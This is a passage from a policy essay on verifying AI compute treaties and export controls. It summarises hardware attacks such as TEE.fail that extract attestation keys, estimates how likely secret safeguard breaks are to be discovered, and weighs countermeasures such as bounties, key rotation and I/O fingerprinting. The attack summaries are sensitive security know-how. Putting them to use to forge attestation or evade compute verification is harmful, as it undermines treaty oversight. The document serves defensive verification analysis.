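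In autumn 2025 researchers published three attacks on this protection, all of which require physical access to the server. Two, Battering RAM and WireTap, worked on servers with DDR4, an older generation of memory. TEE.fail, by a team from Georgia Tech and Purdue University, was the first such attack to work on the current generation, DDR5.

| Attack | Memory | Cost of equipment | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
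| Battering RAM | DDR4 | about $50 | Got around protections on Intel and AMD processors |
| WireTap | DDR4 | under $1,000 | Extracted an Intel attestation key |
| TEE.fail | DDR5 | under $1,000 | Extracted Intel and AMD keys, and used extracted keys against NVIDIA's confidential computing |

According to The Hacker News (2025), some of the keys came from fully updated machines that the makers' systems rated as trusted. The team bought its equipment second-hand and thinks hobbyists could do the same. It was still presenting the attack in 2026, including results on AMD's newest processors.

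Neither maker treated the attack as a fault it had to repair. Intel (2025) repeated that its protection is not meant to stop physical attacks of this kind. AMD's *Compromising Trusted Execution Environments through DDR5 Memory Bus Interposition* (2025) gives the same reason for planning no fix. This position makes sense for the customers they had in mind, such as a bank that rents a server. The bank mainly fears hackers and malicious software, and it can count on the data centre's locks and guards to keep strangers away from the hardware.

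A chip safeguard has to work even when the attacker owns the building that houses the server. The state bound by the agreement, or a company under its control, has the server in its possession and can take as long as it likes to attack it. A verifying state should therefore first expect the kind of physical attack that Intel and AMD exclude from their threat models.

#### What this means for NVIDIA's attestation

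A customer using NVIDIA's confidential computing checks evidence from both the server's processor and the GPU that each is secure. TEE.fail extracted keys from processors, not GPUs. An attacker with those keys can run AI work outside any protection while the customer's check still passes, as SecurityWeek also reports.

This attack would not defeat a location check or the daily firmware check in Fleet Intelligence, because the GPU signs the location reply and the firmware measurements with its own key. Extracting a GPU's key should also be harder, because the GPU's main memory is sealed in the same package as the chip, whereas a server's memory is on separate boards. Nobody has published a cheap way of doing it, but that is only mildly reassuring, since an intelligence service can afford far better equipment than a university can.

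Rules about what a chip computes would be more vulnerable. Suppose a treaty let states train large models only with approved code, and protected software on each server reported what was running. A state that had extracted the server processor's key could forge those reports without tampering with the GPU. It would have to extract a key from every server, unless the verifying state failed to notice that many machines were using the same one.

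Intel began selling the first DDR5 processors affected by TEE.fail in January 2023, 33 months before the method became public in October 2025. An intelligence service could have found and used the same method during that time, and nothing public shows whether any did.

### Perfect security or evidence of tampering

Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025), in *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, set out six ways to check a treaty on large-scale AI. Security features in the chips are only one of them. Two others use devices outside the chips, which intercept data passing between them or measure quantities such as power. The rest rely on people, through whistleblower programmes, interviews with staff and national intelligence. They think that chip features could eventually leave the smallest margin of error, but that they face "severe security challenges", including suppliers whom one side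 doesn't trust. They list the following problems for future research:

- The checking software has to establish what program a chip ran and where the model and data are, even if the operator disguises them.
- Inspectors need a way to scan a finished chip and confirm that its circuits match the published design.
- Someone has to develop security components that are open to inspection and that experts have examined thoroughly, including protection against physical tampering.
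- The makers of leading AI chips then have to adopt those components.

Baker and colleagues add that states may have to replace insecure chips. They expect a determined state could get around both the chip features and the outside devices until research makes substantial progress. Only the measures that rely on people are close to ready.

Ansari (2026), in *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*, accepts most of this but objects to judging hardware by whether a state could ever defeat it. He rates 20 proposed mechanisms for feasibility and finds that the ones treaties need most are the least developed. Some cheap options are also weak. For example, NVIDIA's H100 already counts its own operations, but software can reach the counters because engineers designed them for debugging. He proposes a standard of tamper-evident assurance, as in IAEA inspections, where a violation should leave signs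 that inspectors can find.

Making tampering evident is a more realistic goal than making a chip that no government can open. The Sochi bottles were designed to do this, and they did hold evidence of tampering, but nobody looked for it for two years. The experts who eventually examined them needed a microscope, missed some that had been tampered with, and couldn't persuade a court in most cases. IAEA seals are more useful because inspectors return regularly to examine them, and because a damaged seal is suspicious even if nobody can prove who damaged it.

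If opening a chip usually left marks, inspecting a sample of chips would be an effective way to detect tampering. Suppose a bound state has opened 100 of its 10,000 chips and inspectors examine 300 at random. If every opened chip shows the damage, they have about a 95 per cent chance of finding at least one. If they recognise only 10 in 13, the proportion of salted samples identified from tool marks, the chance is still about 90 per cent. Imperfect tests matter much less to a verifying state trying to learn whether cheating is happening than to a court deciding one athlete's case.

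However, this works only against breaks that require opening the hardware, and only where inspectors may enter the building. A break that uses a firmware flaw or a stolen master key leaves the chip physically untouched.

### What exposed each break

| Case | How long it stayed hidden | What exposed it | The answer from the accused |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sochi bottles | 3 years 3 months | The man who ran the swaps defected | Individuals broke the rules, not the state |
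| Stuxnet | 17 months, or longer for the older version | The worm spread beyond its target | No official acknowledgement |
| Operation Triangulation | Up to about 4 years | The victim's network records | The NSA declined to comment |
| TEE.fail | Not hidden on purpose | The researchers published it | Intel and AMD consider physical attacks out of scope |

None of these safeguards revealed that it had been defeated. The Sochi bottles looked intact, the Natanz panel showed normal speeds, and the iPhones gave their owners no warning.

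A defector is the most informative source because he can say who gave the orders, when the scheme began and which records are false. Rodchenkov also had documents, including a diary. But he had taken part in the scheme, and Russia could dismiss him as a criminal, so his account needed physical evidence from the bottles to support it. The scheme also involved dozens of people in a ministry, two laboratories and a security service, any of whom might have talked.

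Kaspersky's investigation of the attack on itself worked because the company had records that the attackers could not alter. The verifying state could prepare for a similar investigation by storing the raw timings and signatures from every location check, not just the result. Once somebody told investigators what a forgery looks like, they could go back through years of reports. The state would also need information that doesn't pass through the safeguard, such as a data centre's power use.

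Of the four routes, only academic publication can expose a weakness before a state has used it. But the TEE.fail team could not tell whether anyone had already used its method.

### Breaks that never came to light

All of these cases are concealments that failed, except for TEE.fail, where nobody was trying to hide anything. A concealment that succeeded would not be on the list, so the cases can't show what share of breaks come to light. The time that each one stayed hidden is almost as uninformative.

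Suppose that states secretly broke 100 safeguards ten years ago, and that each break had a 5 per cent chance of being exposed every year. About 40 would be public by now, after staying secret for 4.6 years on average. If the yearly chance were 20 per cent, about 89 would be public, after an average of 3.3 years. Counting the breaks not yet exposed, the average time to exposure would be about 20 years in the first case and 5 in the second. An outsider who sees only the exposed cases would have trouble detecting that difference from averages of 4.6 and 3.3 years. The few durations in the table could have come from either case.

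The breaks that were discovered are also unlikely to be typical, because each had a feature that made exposure more likely. Sochi needed a large staff, Stuxnet copied itself, and the people behind Operation Triangulation spied on a company whose business is detecting spying. A small team that forges location reports for a few thousand chips would have none of these features, so the known cases probably make such a break look easier to discover than it is.

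WADA and Kaspersky had good reason to publish what they learned, but a government may hide what it learns, as the United States did with Venona. Some breaks that appear from the public record to have stayed secret may therefore be known to the state they were meant to deceive.

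## How likely a secret chip break is to be discovered

Figures on software flaws give a starting point for estimating how often a secret chip break would come to light. Let *d* be the chance that someone discovers a secret break in a given year. The chance that it stays hidden for *t* years is (1 − *d*)ᵗ, so the chance of discovery within that time is

1 − (1 − *d*)ᵗ

### Starting from software flaws

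Ablon and Bogart's data on BUSBY's flaws gave two annual discovery rates, about 5.7 and 13.5 per cent. At the lower rate, the chance of discovery within five years is 1 − 0.943⁵, or about 25 per cent. At the higher rate, which matches an average life of 6.9 years, it is about 52 per cent. The 52 per cent figure is close to their separate estimate, which doesn't assume a constant risk, that half the flaws become public in about five years. The confidence interval for the average life gives a five-year chance of between 43 and 60 per cent.

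Some people in the trade would put the rate of discovery much higher. Motherboard's *Zero Day Exploits Rarely Discovered By More Than One Group, Study Finds* quotes Brown, of the exploit seller Exodus, who thought a flaw's average life was closer to one year and the longest about three. Exodus's own practices may partly explain these shorter lives, since Ablon and Bogart report that the company said in 2016 that it would tell makers about the flaws in its customer feed after 90 days.

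| Basis for the rate | Chance per year | Within 5 years | Within 10 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| RAND, median year | 5.7% | 25% | 44% |
| RAND, average life of 6.9 years | 13.5% | 52% | 77% |
| Brown, average life of one year | 63% | 99% | Nearly 100% |

None of these rates comes from chips. They are also based on the assumption that the risk is the same every year, but flaws that BUSBY found in 2010 survived less well than those from any other year, perhaps because software makers introduced new protections in 2011. A new generation of chips could similarly end many breaks at once.

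### How much to conclude from silence

Suppose an analyst thinks there is a 30 per cent chance that a state has broken a safeguard, and five years then pass without anyone discovering a break. Out of 1,000 such safeguards, 300 would be broken. If each break had a 5.7 per cent chance of being discovered each year, people would have discovered about 76 of them after five years. That would leave 224 broken safeguards and 700 sound ones, so the chance that the analyst's safeguard is broken would be 224 out of 924, or about 24 per cent. At 13.5 per cent a year, people would have discovered about 155, and the chance would be 145 out of 845, or about 17 per cent.

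In general, if *p* is the initial probability of a break and *D* is the chance that someone would have discovered it by now, the probability after a period of silence is

*p*(1 − *D*) / [*p*(1 − *D*) + (1 − *p*)]

The table applies this formula to other starting points.

| Initial probability | After 5 years at 5.7% | After 5 years at 13.5% | After 10 years at 5.7% | After 10 years at 13.5% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
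| 10% | 8% | 5% | 6% | 3% |
| 30% | 24% | 17% | 19% | 9% |
| 60% | 53% | 42% | 45% | 26% |

The starting estimate affects the result more than five years of silence does, and there is no good evidence for choosing 30 per cent over 10 or 60. Lowering the estimate from 30 per cent to 5 would take about 14 years of silence at the higher discovery rate and 36 at the lower, and data centres will have replaced the chips long before then.

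Even these modest reductions are probably too large, because the calculation assumes that the break existed from the first day. If it began at a random time during the five years, the figures would be 27 and 23 per cent instead of 24 and 17. A state that saves its break for a crisis also leaves observers less to find.

Some breaks may be practically impossible to discover. An article in ;login: (2019), a magazine for computing professionals, points out that outsiders will never see exploits that attackers use only once against valuable targets. For lack of evidence, it assumes that half of all exploits never become public. If half of chip breaks were never discovered and the rest were discovered at a rate of 13.5 per cent a year, five years of silence would lower a 30 per cent probability that a break had occurred only to 24 per cent. However long the silence lasted, the probability would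 never fall below about 18 per cent. The same arithmetic applies to an outsider who thinks the verifying state conceals half of the breaks it discovers.

### Publication, repair and exposure

So far "discovery" has meant a public mention of the flaw, which is what RAND counted. The verifying state also wants to know whether the maker has repaired the flaw and whether anyone used it. A flaw can be published and repaired without anyone learning whether it was used.

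A flaw can disappear without publication, as 21 of BUSBY's did when programmers rewrote the code. Outsiders exposed 75, so unpublished closures were about 28 per cent as common as exposures. If this ratio holds for chips, and outsiders expose breaks at a rate of 13.5 per cent a year, then of 300 broken safeguards, outsiders would expose about 142 within five years, routine changes would close about 40, and about 119 would still be broken in secret. After five years with no break exposed, there would therefore be about a 14 per cent chance that a secret break still works. There would also be about a 5 per cent chance that routine changes have closed a secret break but its false reports are still on file.

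A flaw can also become public without anyone repairing it, as with the physical attacks that Intel and AMD decided not to fix. The verifying state then knows that its safeguard is weak, but not whether the bound state exploited the weakness.

Exposure of past use is the rarest of these events. Attackers had all 18 flaws in Symantec's study before the flaws became public, but people had recognised this for only seven. If that share applied to chip breaks, RAND's higher rate would fall from 13.5 to about 5 per cent a year, and its lower rate from 5.7 to about 2. The chance of exposing past use within five years would then be about 25 per cent at the higher rate and 11 per cent at the lower. These figures are rough because in some of the seven cases the attack itself may have revealed the flaw. Symantec's study also covered malicious files on ordinary computers, whereas a well-forged location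 report might look exactly like a true one.

### Different kinds of break

An average rate is also misleading because some breaks need far more people than others. Baker and colleagues note that the value of a whistleblower programme depends on how many accomplices a violation needs and how loyal they are. Suppose, for illustration, that each person who knows about a break has a one in a thousand chance of revealing it to the other side each year. With *N* people, the yearly chance of a leak is 1 − 0.999ᴺ.

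The table uses this assumption for a stolen master key, a firmware flaw and an operation that extracts keys chip by chip. Only the firmware flaw carries an added risk of rediscovery, which the table sets at the 5 per cent a year given above. Publication of a laboratory method for extracting keys would not show that a state had used it, so the table does not count publication towards the chance of discovery.

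| Break | People who know | Chance of exposure per year | Within 5 years | 30% falls to |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stolen master key | 5 | 0.5% | 2.5% | 29% |
| Firmware flaw | 50 | 10% | 41% | 20% |
| Keys extracted chip by chip | 500 | 39% | 92% | 3% |

The figure of a one in a thousand chance per insider per year is a guess, but it is plausible given the historical cases. At that rate, there would have been about a 10 per cent chance each year of a leak from Tunny's hundred or so insiders, and no word of Tunny reached the Germans. Ultra's many thousands of insiders would be expected to produce several leaks a year, and word of Ultra did reach Germany more than once. The figure doesn't account for the difference between a wartime codebreaker and an engineer who can take a job abroad.

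If the table is even roughly right, five years without a discovery would be good evidence that no large, clumsy operation had taken place, but almost no evidence that a master key had not been stolen. The figures leave out spying and physical inspection, which could catch any of the three, and traces of the hidden computing, which depend on how many chips the state hides.

### Paying researchers to report flaws

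Few people study AI chips, so a chip maker could raise the discovery rate by paying researchers who report flaws. If this doubled RAND's lower rate to 11.4 per cent a year, the chance of publication within five years would rise from 25 to 45 per cent. Ablon and Bogart think such payments could keep attracting new people to examine code that others already consider free of flaws.

One researcher who finds flaws for private buyers told Ablon and Bogart, "I have never cursed a bug bounty for foiling my plans." Bounty hunters and private researchers tend to find different flaws, so a general bounty programme might produce many reports about crashes and few about forged attestation.

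A narrower prize could help. The maker could pay for any false report that its verification server accepts, including those produced by physical attacks, and lend GPUs to researchers who can't afford them. Payments would still do nothing about stolen keys, and intelligence services and smugglers can offer more money. The prize would also do little directly to expose past use unless the maker checked its old records after every report.

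Under the threshold rule, a service that expects to lose its break soon has less reason to save it. Rewards could therefore make some violations happen sooner. This may still be worthwhile for the verifying state, because a break that the bound state uses early and on a small scale is less dangerous than one it saves for a crisis.

### Replacing keys and firmware

Replacing keys regularly limits how long a break remains useful, whether or not anyone knows about it. Suppose a maker replaces its master signing key every two years and a foreign service needs a year to steal each new one. The service can then forge reports only half the time, and it risks detection with each new theft. If each theft has a 10 per cent chance of being detected, the chance that at least one of five thefts in ten years is detected is 41 per cent, compared with 10 per cent for a single theft of a permanent key.

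Replacing certificates could also expose old forgeries. The maker would have to issue a new certificate to every chip in use, and it could check the requests against its list of chips it has made. Any chip that has sent reports for years but isn't on the list must be fake. The forgers could avoid this by copying the identities of real chips in storage, but then two devices might request the same certificate.

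The main objection is that replacing firmware closes more flaws without anyone noticing them, so the discovery rate might even fall. A maker could reduce this problem by continuing to search old firmware for flaws after retiring it. Ablon and Bogart recommend searching old versions of software because people still run them, but for a chip safeguard the purpose would be to learn which past reports to doubt. With AI tools, such searches should take much less work than they did in 2017. They would be useful only if the verifying state had kept the original signed reports.

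New firmware can also make a chip less secure, because a rewrite sometimes opens a path to an old flaw that attackers couldn't reach before, as Ablon and Bogart point out. Many exploit developers test their work against each new version and adapt it, so a service may lose its break for only a week. Replacing firmware or keys also doesn't change the chip's circuits.

A maker also can't replace a master key as easily as a password. Some honest data centres would miss the change and fail their checks, and forgers could hide among them. If the thief has a source inside the maker, the source may pass on each new key.

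### Evidence from outside the chip

A current AI chip draws very roughly one to two kilowatts including cooling, so a state would need 100 to 200 megawatts to run 100,000 hidden chips. That much power requires substations and large cooling plants, which satellites can photograph. The state also has to hire engineers, which other companies will notice, and the models it eventually produces may look too good for the chips it admits to having.

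Harack, Trager and colleagues, in *Verification for International AI Governance*, think that states can learn the broad shape of one another's activities without cooperation, including investments in computing and power, but can't reliably learn in detail what another state computes. A state can therefore detect a data centre from its large power supply without learning whether the work done there breaks a rule.

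This limitation matters most under export controls. China has many data centres that lawfully run domestic chips. If a company put 10,000 smuggled GPUs in a building designed for 100,000 Chinese processors, the GPUs would add perhaps a tenth to the building's power demand, and a satellite couldn't tell the two kinds of chip apart. Under a treaty that capped a country's total computing, the extra demand would be more informative, provided the verifying state knew how much power the declared machines should use.

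#### Moderate use

A state can also keep its violation small. It could hide 500 chips at each of twenty sites, and each site would use a megawatt or less, well within the needs of an ordinary factory. Even the verification system that Baker and colleagues propose is meant for large-scale computing, by which they mean thousands of chips running for several months. A state that stayed below this scale would be outside the system's scope without having to break the chips' safeguards.

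How much a state could do with scattered chips is uncertain. Harack and colleagues deliberately plan for unfavourable conditions, assuming that companies will be able to train large models across many small data centres with little loss of efficiency, and that better algorithms may rapidly raise what a given amount of computing can achieve. If these assumptions hold, moderate use could matter a great deal. If chips at separate sites remain hard to combine, moderate use would bring a state much less than one large hidden cluster.

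Outside evidence may limit the size of a violation even where it can't prevent one. Suppose observers have a 50 per cent chance each year of noticing a hidden programme with 100,000 chips, and a 5 per cent chance of noticing one with 5,000. Over three years, the chance of discovery is 88 per cent for the large programme and 14 per cent for the small one. A cautious state would choose the small one, and the broken safeguard would then do the verifying state much less harm than it might have. But limiting the size of a violation helps little if the treaty bans something that needs few chips, such as running a dangerous model that already exists.

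#### Measuring power and recording traffic

Inspectors could collect better evidence if the bound state cooperated. Baker and colleagues describe power sensors whose readings inspectors would compare with the work the operator says the chips did. The inspectors would also rerun parts of that work on computers they trust, to confirm that the declared programs produce the declared results. If the declared work accounts for all the computing that the power readings imply, little computing could have gone to a hidden training run.

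The most detailed proposal for recording traffic is by Cankaya, Kryś and colleagues (2026), in *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors*. It uses hashes, short codes that a computer calculates from data and that change if anyone alters the data. The system would work as follows:

1. A device sits on every link between the data centre and the outside world. It rewrites the parts of each message where an operator could hide extra information, and it evens out the timing, which could also carry a signal.
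2. The device calculates hashes of everything that passes and sends only the hashes to the verifying state. The operator can watch them through a splitter in the optical fibre, to confirm that the device isn't leaking its secrets.
3. The operator stores the original data.
4. Later, the verifying state picks some of the hashes, and the operator has to supply the matching data to a secure facility. Computers there check that the data match and that the declared work really produces them.

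Neither side has to trust a processor supplied by the other. Cankaya and colleagues consider this essential because an adversary can tamper with a chip during manufacture in ways that are very hard to detect and impossible to repair afterwards. Where the device needs random numbers, both sides contribute to them, so neither can use them to send a hidden message.

The most useful feature for discovering breaks is that the operator commits to a record before knowing which parts inspectors will request. Suppose one record in a thousand conceals forbidden work, and inspectors check 100 random records a day. If every check is reliable, they have a 95 per cent chance of finding at least one false record within a month. A state bound by an agreement that had broken the chips' own attestation would also have to make its false story consistent with this record.

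The proposal has large gaps. The device would stop results from leaving unnoticed but wouldn't directly stop the forbidden work. Cankaya and colleagues assume that someone guards the building against secret communication equipment, and they don't address hidden data centres. Nobody had built the device when they published the design in April, although they thought a small team could make a demonstration version in a few months. The intelligence service that broke the chips would attack the new device too, so the two safeguards might fail together. And a country targeted by export controls has no reason to let American inspectors install anything.

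### Treaties without a best moment to cheat

A verifying state can also make a secret break less valuable without discovering it. In a footnote to his 1979 paper, Axelrod notes that negotiators can sometimes arrange the stages of a treaty so that the stakes stay about the same throughout. Neither side then reaches a point where it would benefit from surprising the other by breaking the treaty. His examples are staged troop withdrawals and some staged arms-control agreements.

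An AI treaty could do this by lowering the limit on training runs a little every six months, instead of halting all large runs on one date. Each side would take the next step only after checking the previous one. A state that cheated at any one stage would gain only a small lead before the other side could stop.

In the model where a state gets a benefit *b* from looking compliant, the payoffs from cheating run from 1 to 32 and average 10.5. With those payoffs, *b* has to exceed about 5.1 to keep the state from ever using a detectable break. If a treaty could spread the same total evenly, so that cheating was worth 10.5 every year, *b* would have to exceed only about 1.7. Below that level, however, the state would use the break at once, because even stakes would give it no reason to wait. Spreading the stakes evenly therefore works best in a treaty that both sides find valuable.

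AI development is also harder to divide into stages than a troop withdrawal. A division that stays behind the line in the first month gives its army little advantage a year later, but a state keeps whatever it learns from a secret training run, so small gains at every stage could add up to a decisive lead. Negotiators can't schedule discoveries either, and a breakthrough in algorithms might suddenly make a modest number of hidden chips very valuable.

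Export controls have no agreed stages, but the United States can still avoid raising the stakes by accident. A sudden ban on all chip sales to a country makes a secret break more valuable and removes most of the benefit of looking compliant. Tightening the rules in steps would avoid the sudden change but give companies time to stockpile chips before the last step.
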